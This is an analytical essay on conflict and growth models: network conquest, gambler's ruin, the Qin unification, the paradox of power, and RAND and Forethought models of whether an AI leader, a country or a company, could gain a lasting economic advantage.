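Suppose m = 0.5 and a central kingdom with 20 units has three neighbours with 10 each, which can reach each other only through the centre. An outer ruler who attacks the centre wins 41 per cent of the time and can expect to hold 12.4 units after that war, a gain of 2.4. But the other two outer rulers would be tempted to attack the winner's new kingdom of 30 units. The winner would have to fight both of them, and an outer ruler who starts the first war has only a 17.5 per cent chance of surviving all three. The expected holding at the end is 8.8 units, less than the original 10, so the outer rulers stay at peace. The central ruler would lose even more by attacking.

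If the centre has 40 units instead, an outer ruler can expect 11.4 units from fighting to the end, and peace breaks down. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich kingdom always breaks the peace in the poor-rewarding case. They also calculated outcomes for thousands of random networks of ten kingdoms, with m at 0.05 and 0.8, and found that peace was more common when resources were more equal. So a spread-out distribution helps keep the peace in this model, but only when m is below 1.

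### Taking territory piece by piece

That peace depends on the winner taking everything at once. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dziubiński and colleagues also let rulers capture one piece of territory at a time. An attacker who wins a battle gains the piece they attacked, and one who loses gives up the piece they attacked from. Hegemony then follows whether m is above or below 1.

With two rulers, a war to the finish leaves one of them with everything, so their expected holdings still add up to the same total. Unless each expects to end up with exactly what they already have, one of them expects to gain and will start the war.

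The gambler's ruin model shows why the larger side benefits even at a low exponent. Suppose 100 equal pieces of territory change hands one at a time, and each side's chance of winning a battle depends on how much it currently holds.

| m | 60 against 40, everything at once | 60 against 40, one piece at a time | 52 against 48, one piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| 1 | 60% | 98% | 66% |
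| 2 | 69% | 99.8% | 71% |

At m = 0.5, a ruler who already has 60 per cent of the territory has a 55 per cent chance of winning a war, which is not worth the risk. If the ruler can fight for one piece at a time, he or she has a 92 per cent chance of taking everything, because each victory makes the next one more likely. Waiting also becomes less attractive, since nobody can take over a large kingdom in one lucky war.

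With three or more rulers, the proof covers networks in which everyone can reach everyone else. In other networks, peace is possible only when some ruler's territory has split into separate pieces.

### How much the winner has to capture

Both versions of the model assume that the winner can use everything it takes. Land and gold come close to this, but skilled people can flee or refuse to work. If the winner can use only a fraction c of the loser's resources, the expected holding becomes the chance of winning times (x + c·y). In the ratio form, an all-or-nothing fight then pays for the stronger side only if

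c > (x/y)¹⁻ᵐ

| m | Capture needed with an edge of 1.1 | With an edge of 1.5 | With an edge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| 20 | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A ruler with a small edge needs a contest that either is very decisive or leaves almost all of the loser's resources usable. This is one reason a 10 per cent edge in a market or a lawsuit is much less dangerous than the same edge in a war over farmland.

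War can also destroy resources on both sides. In a 2020 revision, Dziubiński and colleagues assumed that each war destroys a fixed fraction of what the two rulers have. At m = 2, a ruler with 60 units no longer gains by attacking one with 40 if war destroys more than about 13 per cent. If the attacker has only 1.1 times the defender's resources, a loss of just over 4 per cent is enough to remove the gain.

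Such losses can protect a small state between two large ones. In one of their examples, rulers with 10 and 9 units can reach each other only through a third ruler, m is 16 and each war destroys 20 per cent. If the middle ruler has less than about 1.8 units, nobody attacks, because a large ruler would lose more in the war than it would gain by conquering the middle one, and it cannot reach the other large ruler without doing so.

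### Qin's conquest of China

Dziubiński and colleagues compare their model with the formation of the first Chinese empire. From 475 BC, seven major kingdoms fought each other almost constantly, but for more than a century none eliminated another. After 360 BC, the minister Shang Yang reformed Qin so that it could register all adult men for military service and tax. Qin conquered its six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. It had about 800,000 soldiers, and the table gives estimates for the other kingdoms.

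| Kingdom | Soldiers | Fell in |
|---|---|---|
| Han | 300,000 | 230 BC |
| Wei | 400,000 | 225 BC |
| Chu | 800,000 | 223 BC |
| Zhao | 500,000 | 222 BC |
| Yan | 300,000 | 222 BC |
| Qi | 600,000 | 221 BC |

In the model, a ruler who can reach all the others should attack the weakest first if m is above 1. Han and Wei fit this prediction, but Chu had the largest army of the six states and fell third, while Yan was as weak as Han and lasted eight years longer. Dziubiński and colleagues explain the order partly by distance, since Qin attacked nearby states and befriended remote ones. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because many different orders would be consistent with the model if the network were chosen to fit them.

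Qin first invaded Chu with 200,000 men, lost to an army of about 500,000, and came back the next year with 600,000. In the basic model, that defeat would have eliminated Qin. Real rulers can risk part of their forces and try again, which helps a side that expects to win most of its battles.

If Qin had fought these armies in this order and added each defeated army to its own, it would have had an 8 per cent chance of winning all six wars at m = 0.5, 22 per cent at m = 1 and 55 per cent at m = 2. Its success would be fairly good evidence for a high exponent if the case had been chosen at random, but Dziubiński and colleagues chose it, and list Rome, Persia and others beside it, because an empire emerged. Cases in which many states coexisted for centuries would be a better test.

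Qin also had only 22 per cent of the soldiers. In the 2020 revision, if threatened rulers can pool their defences freely and m is large, hegemony arises only when one ruler has more than half of all resources. Qin's conquest therefore depended on its rivals not combining effectively.

### Hegemony and outsiders

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, considered such cases and explained hegemony differently. In their model at most one unit of land changes hands in each period. A society's security depends on the ratio

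(A + its own power) / (A + its rival's power)

where A is the strength of outsiders who can disrupt both societies from behind a sea, desert or mountain range. Below a certain threshold, a society loses land fairly often. Above it, losses become extremely rare.

In the two-society example, land moves in either direction with equal probability while both societies have some, as in a fair gambler's ruin. Once one society has all the land, its ratio is so high that a rival needs extraordinary luck to regain any. Hegemony is common in this model because it lasts, even though neither side has an advantage in the struggle that leads to it. The more powerful society's hegemonies last longer.

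Strong outsiders remove this security. A hegemon with a power of 100 has a ratio of 11 if A is 10, but only 2 if A is 100. If the threshold is 2, a hegemon in the second case loses land as easily as a society that holds only part of the territory, and hegemony is no more common than any other division of the land.

Levine and Modica estimate that a single state ruled China for 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87 per cent of 1,617 years and Persia for 84 per cent of 1,201 years. The main exceptions are India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe. Levine and Modica attribute India's exception to invaders from central Asia, and Europe's to the Vikings and later England, which intervened in European wars on the weaker side. England had about 8 per cent of continental Europe's population, while Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's.

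The percentages depend on when the count begins, and all three counts begin with a hegemony. Adding the 254 years of war before 221 BC lowers China's figure to 64 per cent. Population is also a poor measure of outside strength, since the Mongols conquered China despite their small numbers. Still, the exceptions are large enough to show that hegemony is not inevitable even where conquest is possible. Levine and Modica (2022) later found in *Survival of the Weakest* that either a hegemony or a balance of power can emerge.

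### Independence and recovery

The 98 per cent in the gambler's-ruin example also depends on the rounds being independent. Suppose instead that one side has a 52 per cent chance of having the better weapon, and that the better weapon wins every round. The favoured side then takes everything only 52 per cent of the time, however many rounds there are. Before multiplying the odds of many contests, an analyst should check that the contests do not all depend on the same piece of luck.

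Rounds can also depend on each other because players react to the score. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, analysed a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a set number of victories ahead. This is gambler's ruin between equal players who choose how hard to try in each round. Each victory increases the winner's motivation relative to the loser's. Once the gap is large enough, the loser practically gives up, even if the finish is still far away. A few lucky early wins can therefore decide a contest between equals.

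Deng and colleagues found that leads become temporary if the score sometimes resets to zero, because the player who is behind still has a reason to try. A similar reset happens in war when a conquered people regains its independence or a beaten army rebuilds. Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, argue that the societies that last are those that try to retake lost land, since invaders would otherwise take their territory bit by bit.

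Recovery mostly affects how long a balance lasts. In the first example, each player starts with 50 units and one has a 52 per cent chance of winning each round. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance after each round that both return to their starting positions. The favoured player still eventually wins 98 per cent of the time, but the average contest lasts about 21,000 rounds instead of about 1,200. If the chance of a return is 5 per cent, it lasts about 30 million rounds. Frequent enough recovery can therefore preserve a balance almost indefinitely, even though one side keeps its edge.

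## Whether a lead grows or shrinks over time

An actor can also pull ahead without taking anything from its rivals. A company that spends its income on research, or a country that spends its income on factories, may grow faster than its rivals because it started out larger. Whether it does depends on how well capability produces more capability and how quickly rivals can copy it.

### The reinvestment exponent

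In the simplest growth model, an actor's capability C grows at the rate

dC/dt = g·Cᵇ

where g is a constant and b is the *reinvestment exponent*. At b = 1, an actor with twice the capability adds twice as much each year, so both grow by the same percentage. If b is below 1, percentage growth slows as an actor gets larger, perhaps because it has already made the easiest discoveries. If b is above 1, percentage growth speeds up.

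Suppose two actors start with 1.1 and 1.0 units of capability, and g is 1. With b = 0.5, they have 36.6 and 36.0 units at time 10, so the ratio has fallen to 1.02. With b = 1, the ratio stays at 1.1. With b = 2, they have 110 and 10 units at time 0.9, a ratio of 11. If the smaller actor initially grows at 10 per cent a year, time 0.9 is nine years after the start. Soon afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite capability, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

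These cases run at very different speeds, so it helps to compare them when the follower has grown by the same amount.

| b | Ratio when the follower has grown 10-fold | Ratio when it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11 | infinite |

An exponent b slightly above 1 makes the lead grow, but very slowly. Someone who argues that increasing returns will let the leader dominate therefore needs to say how far b exceeds 1 and how much growth is still to come.

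A lead can also shrink as a ratio while growing as a difference. With b = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.02, but the difference rises from 0.1 units to about 0.6. The leader's advantage almost disappears if the contest follows the ratio form, but grows about sixfold if it follows the difference form with a fixed k.

Economists disagree about whether AI could push b above 1 for a whole economy. Today, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. A report on explosive growth from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy considers the theory that if AI automates work fast enough, capital and technology alone could have increasing returns, because output could then pay for more machines that do people's work. The report's counter-arguments include diminishing returns to research and the chance that a few tasks nobody can automate will slow down the rest.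 It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Forethought finds the theory fairly convincing but acknowledges that most economists don't expect even human-level AI to speed up growth much.

### Imitation

A follower can copy things that the leader had to discover. Suppose the leader grows by 30 per cent a year through its own research, while the follower grows by 20 per cent through its own research and also closes a quarter of the gap each year. If R is the ratio between them, copying adds a quarter of R − 1 to the follower's growth. The lead stops changing when

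30% = 20% + 25% × (R − 1)

which gives R = 1.4. At that point the gap is 40 per cent of the follower's capability, copying adds 10 percentage points to its growth, and both grow by 30 per cent.

A lead that starts at 1.1 rises to 1.27 after three years and 1.38 after ten, then levels off at 1.4. A lead that starts at 2 shrinks towards the same level. If the follower copies only an eighth of the gap each year, the lead settles at 1.8. An actor that is always better at research can therefore stay ahead forever without coming close to hegemony.

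In this example, the leader's extra growth is always 10 percentage points. When b is above 1, its extra growth increases with its lead, and so does the amount there is to copy. If the follower copies a share s of the gap each year, a small lead widens when

(b − 1) × (the follower's own growth rate) > s

With b = 2 and s = 25 per cent, imitation erases a small lead as long as the follower grows by less than 25 per cent a year through its own efforts. Above that rate, the lead widens. With b = 1.5, the threshold is 50 per cent. A lead that imitation has been closing for decades can therefore start to widen when everyone's growth speeds up, even if copying gets no harder.

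Past cases of lost technological leads don't show that imitation would erode a lead when growth is much faster. Sytsma notes that Britain once had a monopoly on machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, and that both leads eroded, but this happened in economies that grew by a few per cent a year.

Some gaps widened even at low growth rates. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* estimates that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A difference in growth of only about 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to produce that change. Most of the technology that made Britain rich has been public knowledge for generations, so a country can be free to copy a technology and still be unable to use it.

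### Leads in months and leads in capability

People often describe a lead in AI as a number of months, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If both actors grow by the same formula and neither copies the other, this lag never changes, because the follower takes the same path later. In the example with b = 2, the follower is always 0.09 units of time behind, while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 1.1 to 11.

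To turn a lag into a ratio, raise the yearly growth factor to the power of the lag in years.

| Follower's lag | Growth in capability per year | Leader's edge |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 10-fold | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 100-fold | 3.2 |

If growth speeds up from 1.2-fold to tenfold a year while a follower's lag falls from 24 months to six, the follower gets closer in time but falls further behind in capability. If progress slows down instead, a follower can drop from six months behind to two years behind while its capability gets closer to the leader's.

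A very large edge can also be very brief. Suppose growth with b = 2 stops at a physical limit of 1,000 units. When the leader gets there, the follower has only about 11 units, so the leader's edge is about 92. But the follower reaches 1,000 units 0.09 units of time later, which is about 11 months if it initially grew at 10 per cent a year. The leader's chance of lasting dominance then depends on whether it can do something in those 11 months that the follower cannot later undo.

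### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, combines reinvestment and imitation in one model. Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

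dx/dt = λ₁·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λ₂·z

dh/dt = λ₃·h + μ·y

Here y is the gap in income, which depends on the other gaps and on ordinary capital. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself, so a λ of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. The other letters describe how one gap affects another: β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how much its use of AI expands when its AI improves, and μ is how much of its extra income goes into hardware. If a bloc wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware limits its use.

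The model has three feedback loops that can make the income gap run away:

- In an *intelligence explosion*, better AI speeds up AI research by more than imitation can offset, so λ₁ is positive.
- In a *development flywheel*, wider use improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. This can overcome imitation if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. If both λs are −0.2, the product of β and ρ has to be above 0.04, so values of 0.3 each are enough.
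- In a *hardware moat*, income pays for hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI and raises income again.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of parameters. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to income either quickly or slowly. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gave the leader about a sevenfold advantage in a single dimension.

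Sytsma counted how many runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With a gap that large, a leader that puts a tenth of its income into hardware spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten. The table gives the average results across all head starts and investment speeds.

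| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The blocs are returning to equality | 21% |
| The system is unstable, but the gap is below 100-fold | 28% |
| The gap has reached 100-fold | 51% |

The share that reached 100-fold ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. The share that returned to equality stayed close to 20 per cent throughout, so a longer head start mostly made unstable cases more extreme. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, so a lead can still be small by then even if it is on a path that never returns to equality.

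The 51 per cent depends heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λ₁, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. The values were spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive λ₁, which builds in the assumption that a lead in AI quality feeds itself. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is only a one in five chance that λ₁ is positive should expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time.

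The top of the range is also speculative. Sytsma started from estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software, then assumed that half of this progress would matter for technology in general and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself. There is no historical evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma let them vary from 0 to 1.

Of the 82 runs that reached a 100-fold lead without a positive λ₁, 80 got there through the hardware moat and only two through the flywheel. A flywheel usually runs short of hardware as use expands, and from then on the leader's ability to pay for more hardware matters most. Sytsma gives a median time to dominance of about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, although a few runs with an explosion took only three.

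Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, and *ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have opened within 20 years.

| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
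|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

With an intelligence explosion, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough, and much less often if it starts late. Sytsma concludes that early, weak action does more than late, strong action. The results support this better for intelligence explosions than for the slower loops, where strong denial works nearly as well when it starts at a fivefold gap as when it starts earlier. The simulations change the parameters directly, so they don't test whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce such restrictions.

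The model's most important limit is that it covers income, not power. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could force the other to do anything, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means enough superiority for world domination. The model also has only two blocs, so it cannot represent several weaker actors trading or allying with each other. Its λs are constant, so copying never gets easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size.

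### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

for a country's output, where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. This is the growth model with b = 2, so without trade or copying, the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything.

Trade changes which economy counts as the largest. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output, but if the other countries trade with each other, they form an economy three times as large, which would outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. RAND's model has no such threshold because it already divides the world into two blocs.

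Forethought thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly pass 50 per cent of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A bare majority would become dominance only after a lot of growth. Under the same formula, a bloc that starts with 51 per cent of the world economy has 62 per cent by the time the other bloc has grown tenfold, and 98 per cent by the time the other has grown 25-fold. The other bloc would then have only 2 per cent, even though it would be 25 times as rich as at the start.

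Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought gives the example of a break in trade that reduces every country's output to a third. If the losses were equal, the leader would keep its share, and it could soon make up the loss with output doubling every year or faster.

Forethought finds the objection about copying more convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Rivals can also take apart any product they buy to learn how it works. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It finds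 it unclear whether any country would make that effort.

A commenter on Forethought's essay replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because few people would know anything worth stealing. Both arguments may be right about different things. Research methods could become easier to keep secret while robots and chips remain easy to copy. The leader would then keep its advantage longer in AI than in manufacturing.

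Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake it, reaching $512 trillion. If capital doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended. Forethought later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond human level by then.

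A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something that others could not get back. Forethought gives the example of energy in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed this energy in proportion to their economies, a country with 90 per cent of world output would get 90 per cent of it and keep it even after the others caught up in technology.

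### Telling a widening lead from a persistent one

A lead can widen for several years and then level off. In the imitation example, it rose from 1.1 to 1.27 in three years but stopped at 1.4. As a lead grows, it widens more slowly if imitation is the stronger effect and faster if reinvestment is. To tell which is happening, an analyst needs the ratio of capabilities on at least three dates, because two dates show only that the lead has changed.

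The dates also have to be far enough apart to cover several product releases. A company that releases a major model every seven months will seem to fall steadily behind and then suddenly catch up, much as Google did in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model a score of 53 on the firm's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. Anyone who measured the gap just before the new release would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

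Growth rates provide another test. In the simple growth model, an actor's percentage growth rate is proportional to C to the power b − 1. If growth doubles from 20 to 40 per cent a year while capability rises a hundredfold, b is about 1.15. This estimate holds only if the actor's own capability caused the faster growth. If investors put more money into the whole industry, every company may grow faster even if none of them has increasing returns. It is safer to compare actors at the same time and check whether the larger ones grow by a higher percentage.

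### The evidence from AI

The leading AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, which could push b above 1. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026 but could not yet design its successor alone. The share of code that AI writes overstates how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 60 per cent as long, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

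In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

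These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could matter a lot without yet making the whole process much faster. The October report is better evidence about the pace of research, since it assessed that question directly, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success in an interview. But the report predates the latest gains and could go out of date quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement signed by senior people at several leading labs. It warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

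Faster research could increase the leader's edge even if it sped up every lab equally. If automation raised everyone's growth from tenfold to a hundredfold a year and a follower stayed six months behind, the leader would go from 3.2 times the follower's level to 10 times.

The same calculation applies to open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card lag by a year or less. How much that lag matters depends on how fast costs fall. At Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, someone six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much as the leader for the same performance. If costs fell a hundredfold a year, someone only four months behind would pay about 4.6 times as much.

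Comparisons of released models also leave out the time before release. When Artificial Analysis published its results for Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, only selected users had access. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that everyone could use the model. Outsiders cannot tell from this two-week delay how long Google's own researchers had been using it.

If a company uses its best model internally for three months before release, and the public's alternatives are six months behind released models, the public is nine months behind the company. With costs falling 13-fold a year, this raises the company's advantage from 3.6-fold to 6.8-fold. The company can also use those three months to work on the next model, so its lead could start to become self-reinforcing before anyone outside could detect it.

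## How rivals respond: arming, giving up and combining

A country that sees a rival pulling ahead can put more of its resources into weapons, give up the struggle or look for allies. A company or a political party has similar choices. These responses can cancel the leader's advantage or make it much larger, so an analyst who holds the rivals' behaviour fixed may misjudge the outcome even with the correct contest function.

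### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller rivals often gain ground because they have reason to put relatively more into fighting. He called this the *paradox of power*, since it seems natural that the strong should grow stronger and the weak weaker.

Suppose two sides have resources R₁ and R₂, and each divides them between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which the ratio form divides according to how much each side puts into fighting, F₁ and F₂. If each unit of productive effort yields one unit of income, side 1 receives

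I₁ = [F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)] × (R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂)

Write p₁ and p₂ for the two shares and I for the whole pool. One more unit of fighting raises side 1's share by m·p₁·p₂/F₁, but it also shrinks the pool by one unit, of which side 1 would have received p₁. Side 1 does best where the gain equals the loss, and the same goes for side 2, so

F₁ = m·p₂·I

F₂ = m·p₁·I

If side 1 fought more than side 2, it would have the smaller share under the first equation, but fighting more gives it the larger one. Both equations can therefore hold only if the two sides fight equally and split the pool in half. Each side puts m/(2(1 + m)) of the two sides' combined resources into fighting, however those resources are divided between them.

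If two sides have 75 and 25 units of resources and m = 1, each fights with 25 units, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. At a higher m, the poorer side would like to fight with more than 25 units but has no more, so the richer side gets ahead.

| m | Richer side's fighting | Poorer side's fighting | Richer side's share | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
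|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 25 | 62% | 26.7 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 25 | 79% | 31.7 | 8.7 |

The richer side starts with three times the poorer side's resources. At m = 2 it ends up with only 1.7 times the poorer side's income, so the poorer side has gained ground, but at m = 4 it ends up with 3.7 times as much. The paradox disappears at about m = 3.4. Even where the paradox holds, the poorer side's gain may be only relative. At m = 1 the poorer side ends up with the 25 units it could have produced in peace, while the richer side loses two thirds of its income.

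The effect is very strong when the richer side's edge is small. In this model the two sides' incomes are exactly equal as long as m is no more than 2/(e − 1), where e is the ratio of the richer side's resources to the poorer side's. If e is 1.1, incomes are equal for any m up to 20. With the same edge and m = 20, the richer side would win 87 per cent of the time if both sides put everything into fighting. But the equality is ruinous, because at m = 20 the two sides together put 95 per cent of their resources into fighting.

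### What the paradox depends on

The model treats resources as equally useful for production and fighting. If one side is more productive, it loses more output for each person it moves into the army. Skaperdas (2005) shows in *Anarchy*, a review of economic models of conflict, that the ratio of the two sides' weapons depends only on m and their relative productivity, provided both still produce something. At m = 1, a country twice as productive as its rival builds 71 per cent as many weapons and gets 41 per cent of the combined output.

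Skaperdas compares this with the tribal federations of Central Asia that conquered richer and more settled states. He also cites Francisco Gonzalez, who found conditions in which adopting a better technology would leave a country worse off, even if the technology were free. An analyst therefore has to ask whether a new capability improves production or weapons. Better production can weaken its owner in this kind of struggle by giving it a reason to disarm, which better weapons do not do in the same way.

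Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally. When people dislike risk, or when the two sides produce different goods that are more useful together, extra resources usually bring more power. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), which implements Hirshleifer's equations in software, also shows how much the common pool matters. In the model, either side can capture any of the income. A rich country that could protect most of its output would lose much less than the table shows.

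### Laboratory tests

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people. Paired players each divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the ratio form determined each player's share of their joint output. Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* describes 12 treatments, which varied how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner or met a new one each round.

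The poorer players gained on the richer ones only in the treatments where the theory predicted it. Players also fought more when m was 4. But they generally fought somewhat less than the theory predicted, and poor players rarely put everything into fighting when that was their best choice. Abbink points out that when the theory predicts that players will spend everything, mistakes can only lower average spending.

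Durham and colleagues thought some players were learning to cooperate, because choices were further from the prediction when partners stayed together, and further from it in the sixteenth round than overall. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a stronger effect in a related game: when players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a costly early period of conflict.

In experiments where players compete for a fixed prize and produce nothing, by contrast, Abbink reports that people regularly spend far more than they should. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, had groups of three compete for a prize of 180 tokens at m = 1, where the best choice is to spend 40 tokens whatever the budget. Players with budgets of 90 spent 46 on average, those with 180 spent 70, and those with 540 spent 46.

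The richest players were no more aggressive than the poorest, perhaps because winning mattered less to them. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show what a poor player does against a rich one. Together, these studies support the prediction that poorer rivals fight relatively harder, but they give little reason to trust the exact amounts.

### When anarchy lasts

In economics, anarchy means that rivals seize and defend resources without any authority above them. Hirshleifer's examples in a 2009 reprint of *Anarchy and its breakdown* include gang warfare in Chicago, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals competing for females. Anarchy can be stable, but Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

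The limit on decisiveness follows from a simple calculation. Suppose two sides hold territory, each spends the same fraction of its territory's yield on fighting, and the ratio form decides how much territory each holds next year. If the ratio of their territories is r this year, it will be r to the power m next year. At m = 0.5, a ratio of 1.1 falls to 1.05 and then 1.02. At m = 2, it grows every year, as the edge between the two catering firms did when one relation was squared. The dividing line is m = 1, above which the smaller side can hold its ground only by spending a larger fraction of its yield than its opponent does.

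This is much stricter than the limit of 20 that an edge of 1.1 allows in the paradox of power. The two sides here are fighting over the land that pays for the next fight, rather than over one year's income. Neither side fights harder after losing, whereas the poorer side in the paradox of power can. A balance is therefore much less secure when rivals compete for the source of their strength than when they compete for the income it produces.

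The income condition can fail even when the two sides are equal. In the model of production and fighting, two sides that start with 50 units each are both left with 50/(1 + m). If each side needs 20 units to survive, both survive at any m up to 1.5, but at m = 2 each gets only 16.7.

According to Hirshleifer, anarchy then gives way either to a hierarchy or to *amorphy*, in which nobody holds territory and everyone takes what they can find. Abbink describes something like amorphy in an experiment by John Duffy and Minseong Kim, in which each member of a group of ten chose whether to produce or to prey on producers. In one session the producers spent so little on defence that in some rounds everybody became a predator and nothing was produced.

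### Settling without a fight

Rivals can also arm and then agree to divide the prize, which usually benefits both because war is destructive. Skaperdas shows that such a settlement need not mean fewer weapons. Suppose two equal sides contest 100 units at m = 1, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If they expect to fight, each spends 20 on weapons and nets 20 on average. If they expect to divide the prize according to their strength, each spends 25, because a larger prize is at stake, and nets 25.

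The rule for dividing the prize affects how much each side spends on arms. If the two sides share equally what a war would have destroyed and divide only the rest by strength, each spends 20 and ends up with 30. Skaperdas takes this as a reason to think that norms against threats can reduce arming even when nobody can enforce them.

A settlement is harder to keep if one war could eliminate a rival permanently. Suppose the loser of a war disappears, and the winner gets all 100 units next year without having to arm. Peace brings each side 30 units in both years. War brings each side 20 this year and an even chance of 100 next year, which is worth 50 on average. War is therefore better for both sides if they value next year's units more than half as much as this year's. Patience makes equals more likely to attack each other here, although it often makes cooperation easier in repeated games.

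### When the weaker side gives up

Under the ratio form, both sides always spend something. If one side spent nothing, the other could take the whole prize by spending a penny, and the first would then gain by spending a penny too. Hirshleifer thought this a serious flaw, because countries do sometimes surrender or live in peace without arming. Under the difference form, a side that spends nothing keeps some chance of winning, so surrender and unarmed peace are both possible.

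In a 1989 example from Hirshleifer, k is 0.04 and each unit of effort costs 1. One side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing. The second side still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning, worth 6.7. Matching its opponent's effort would give it an even chance, worth 50, but would cost 65.8.

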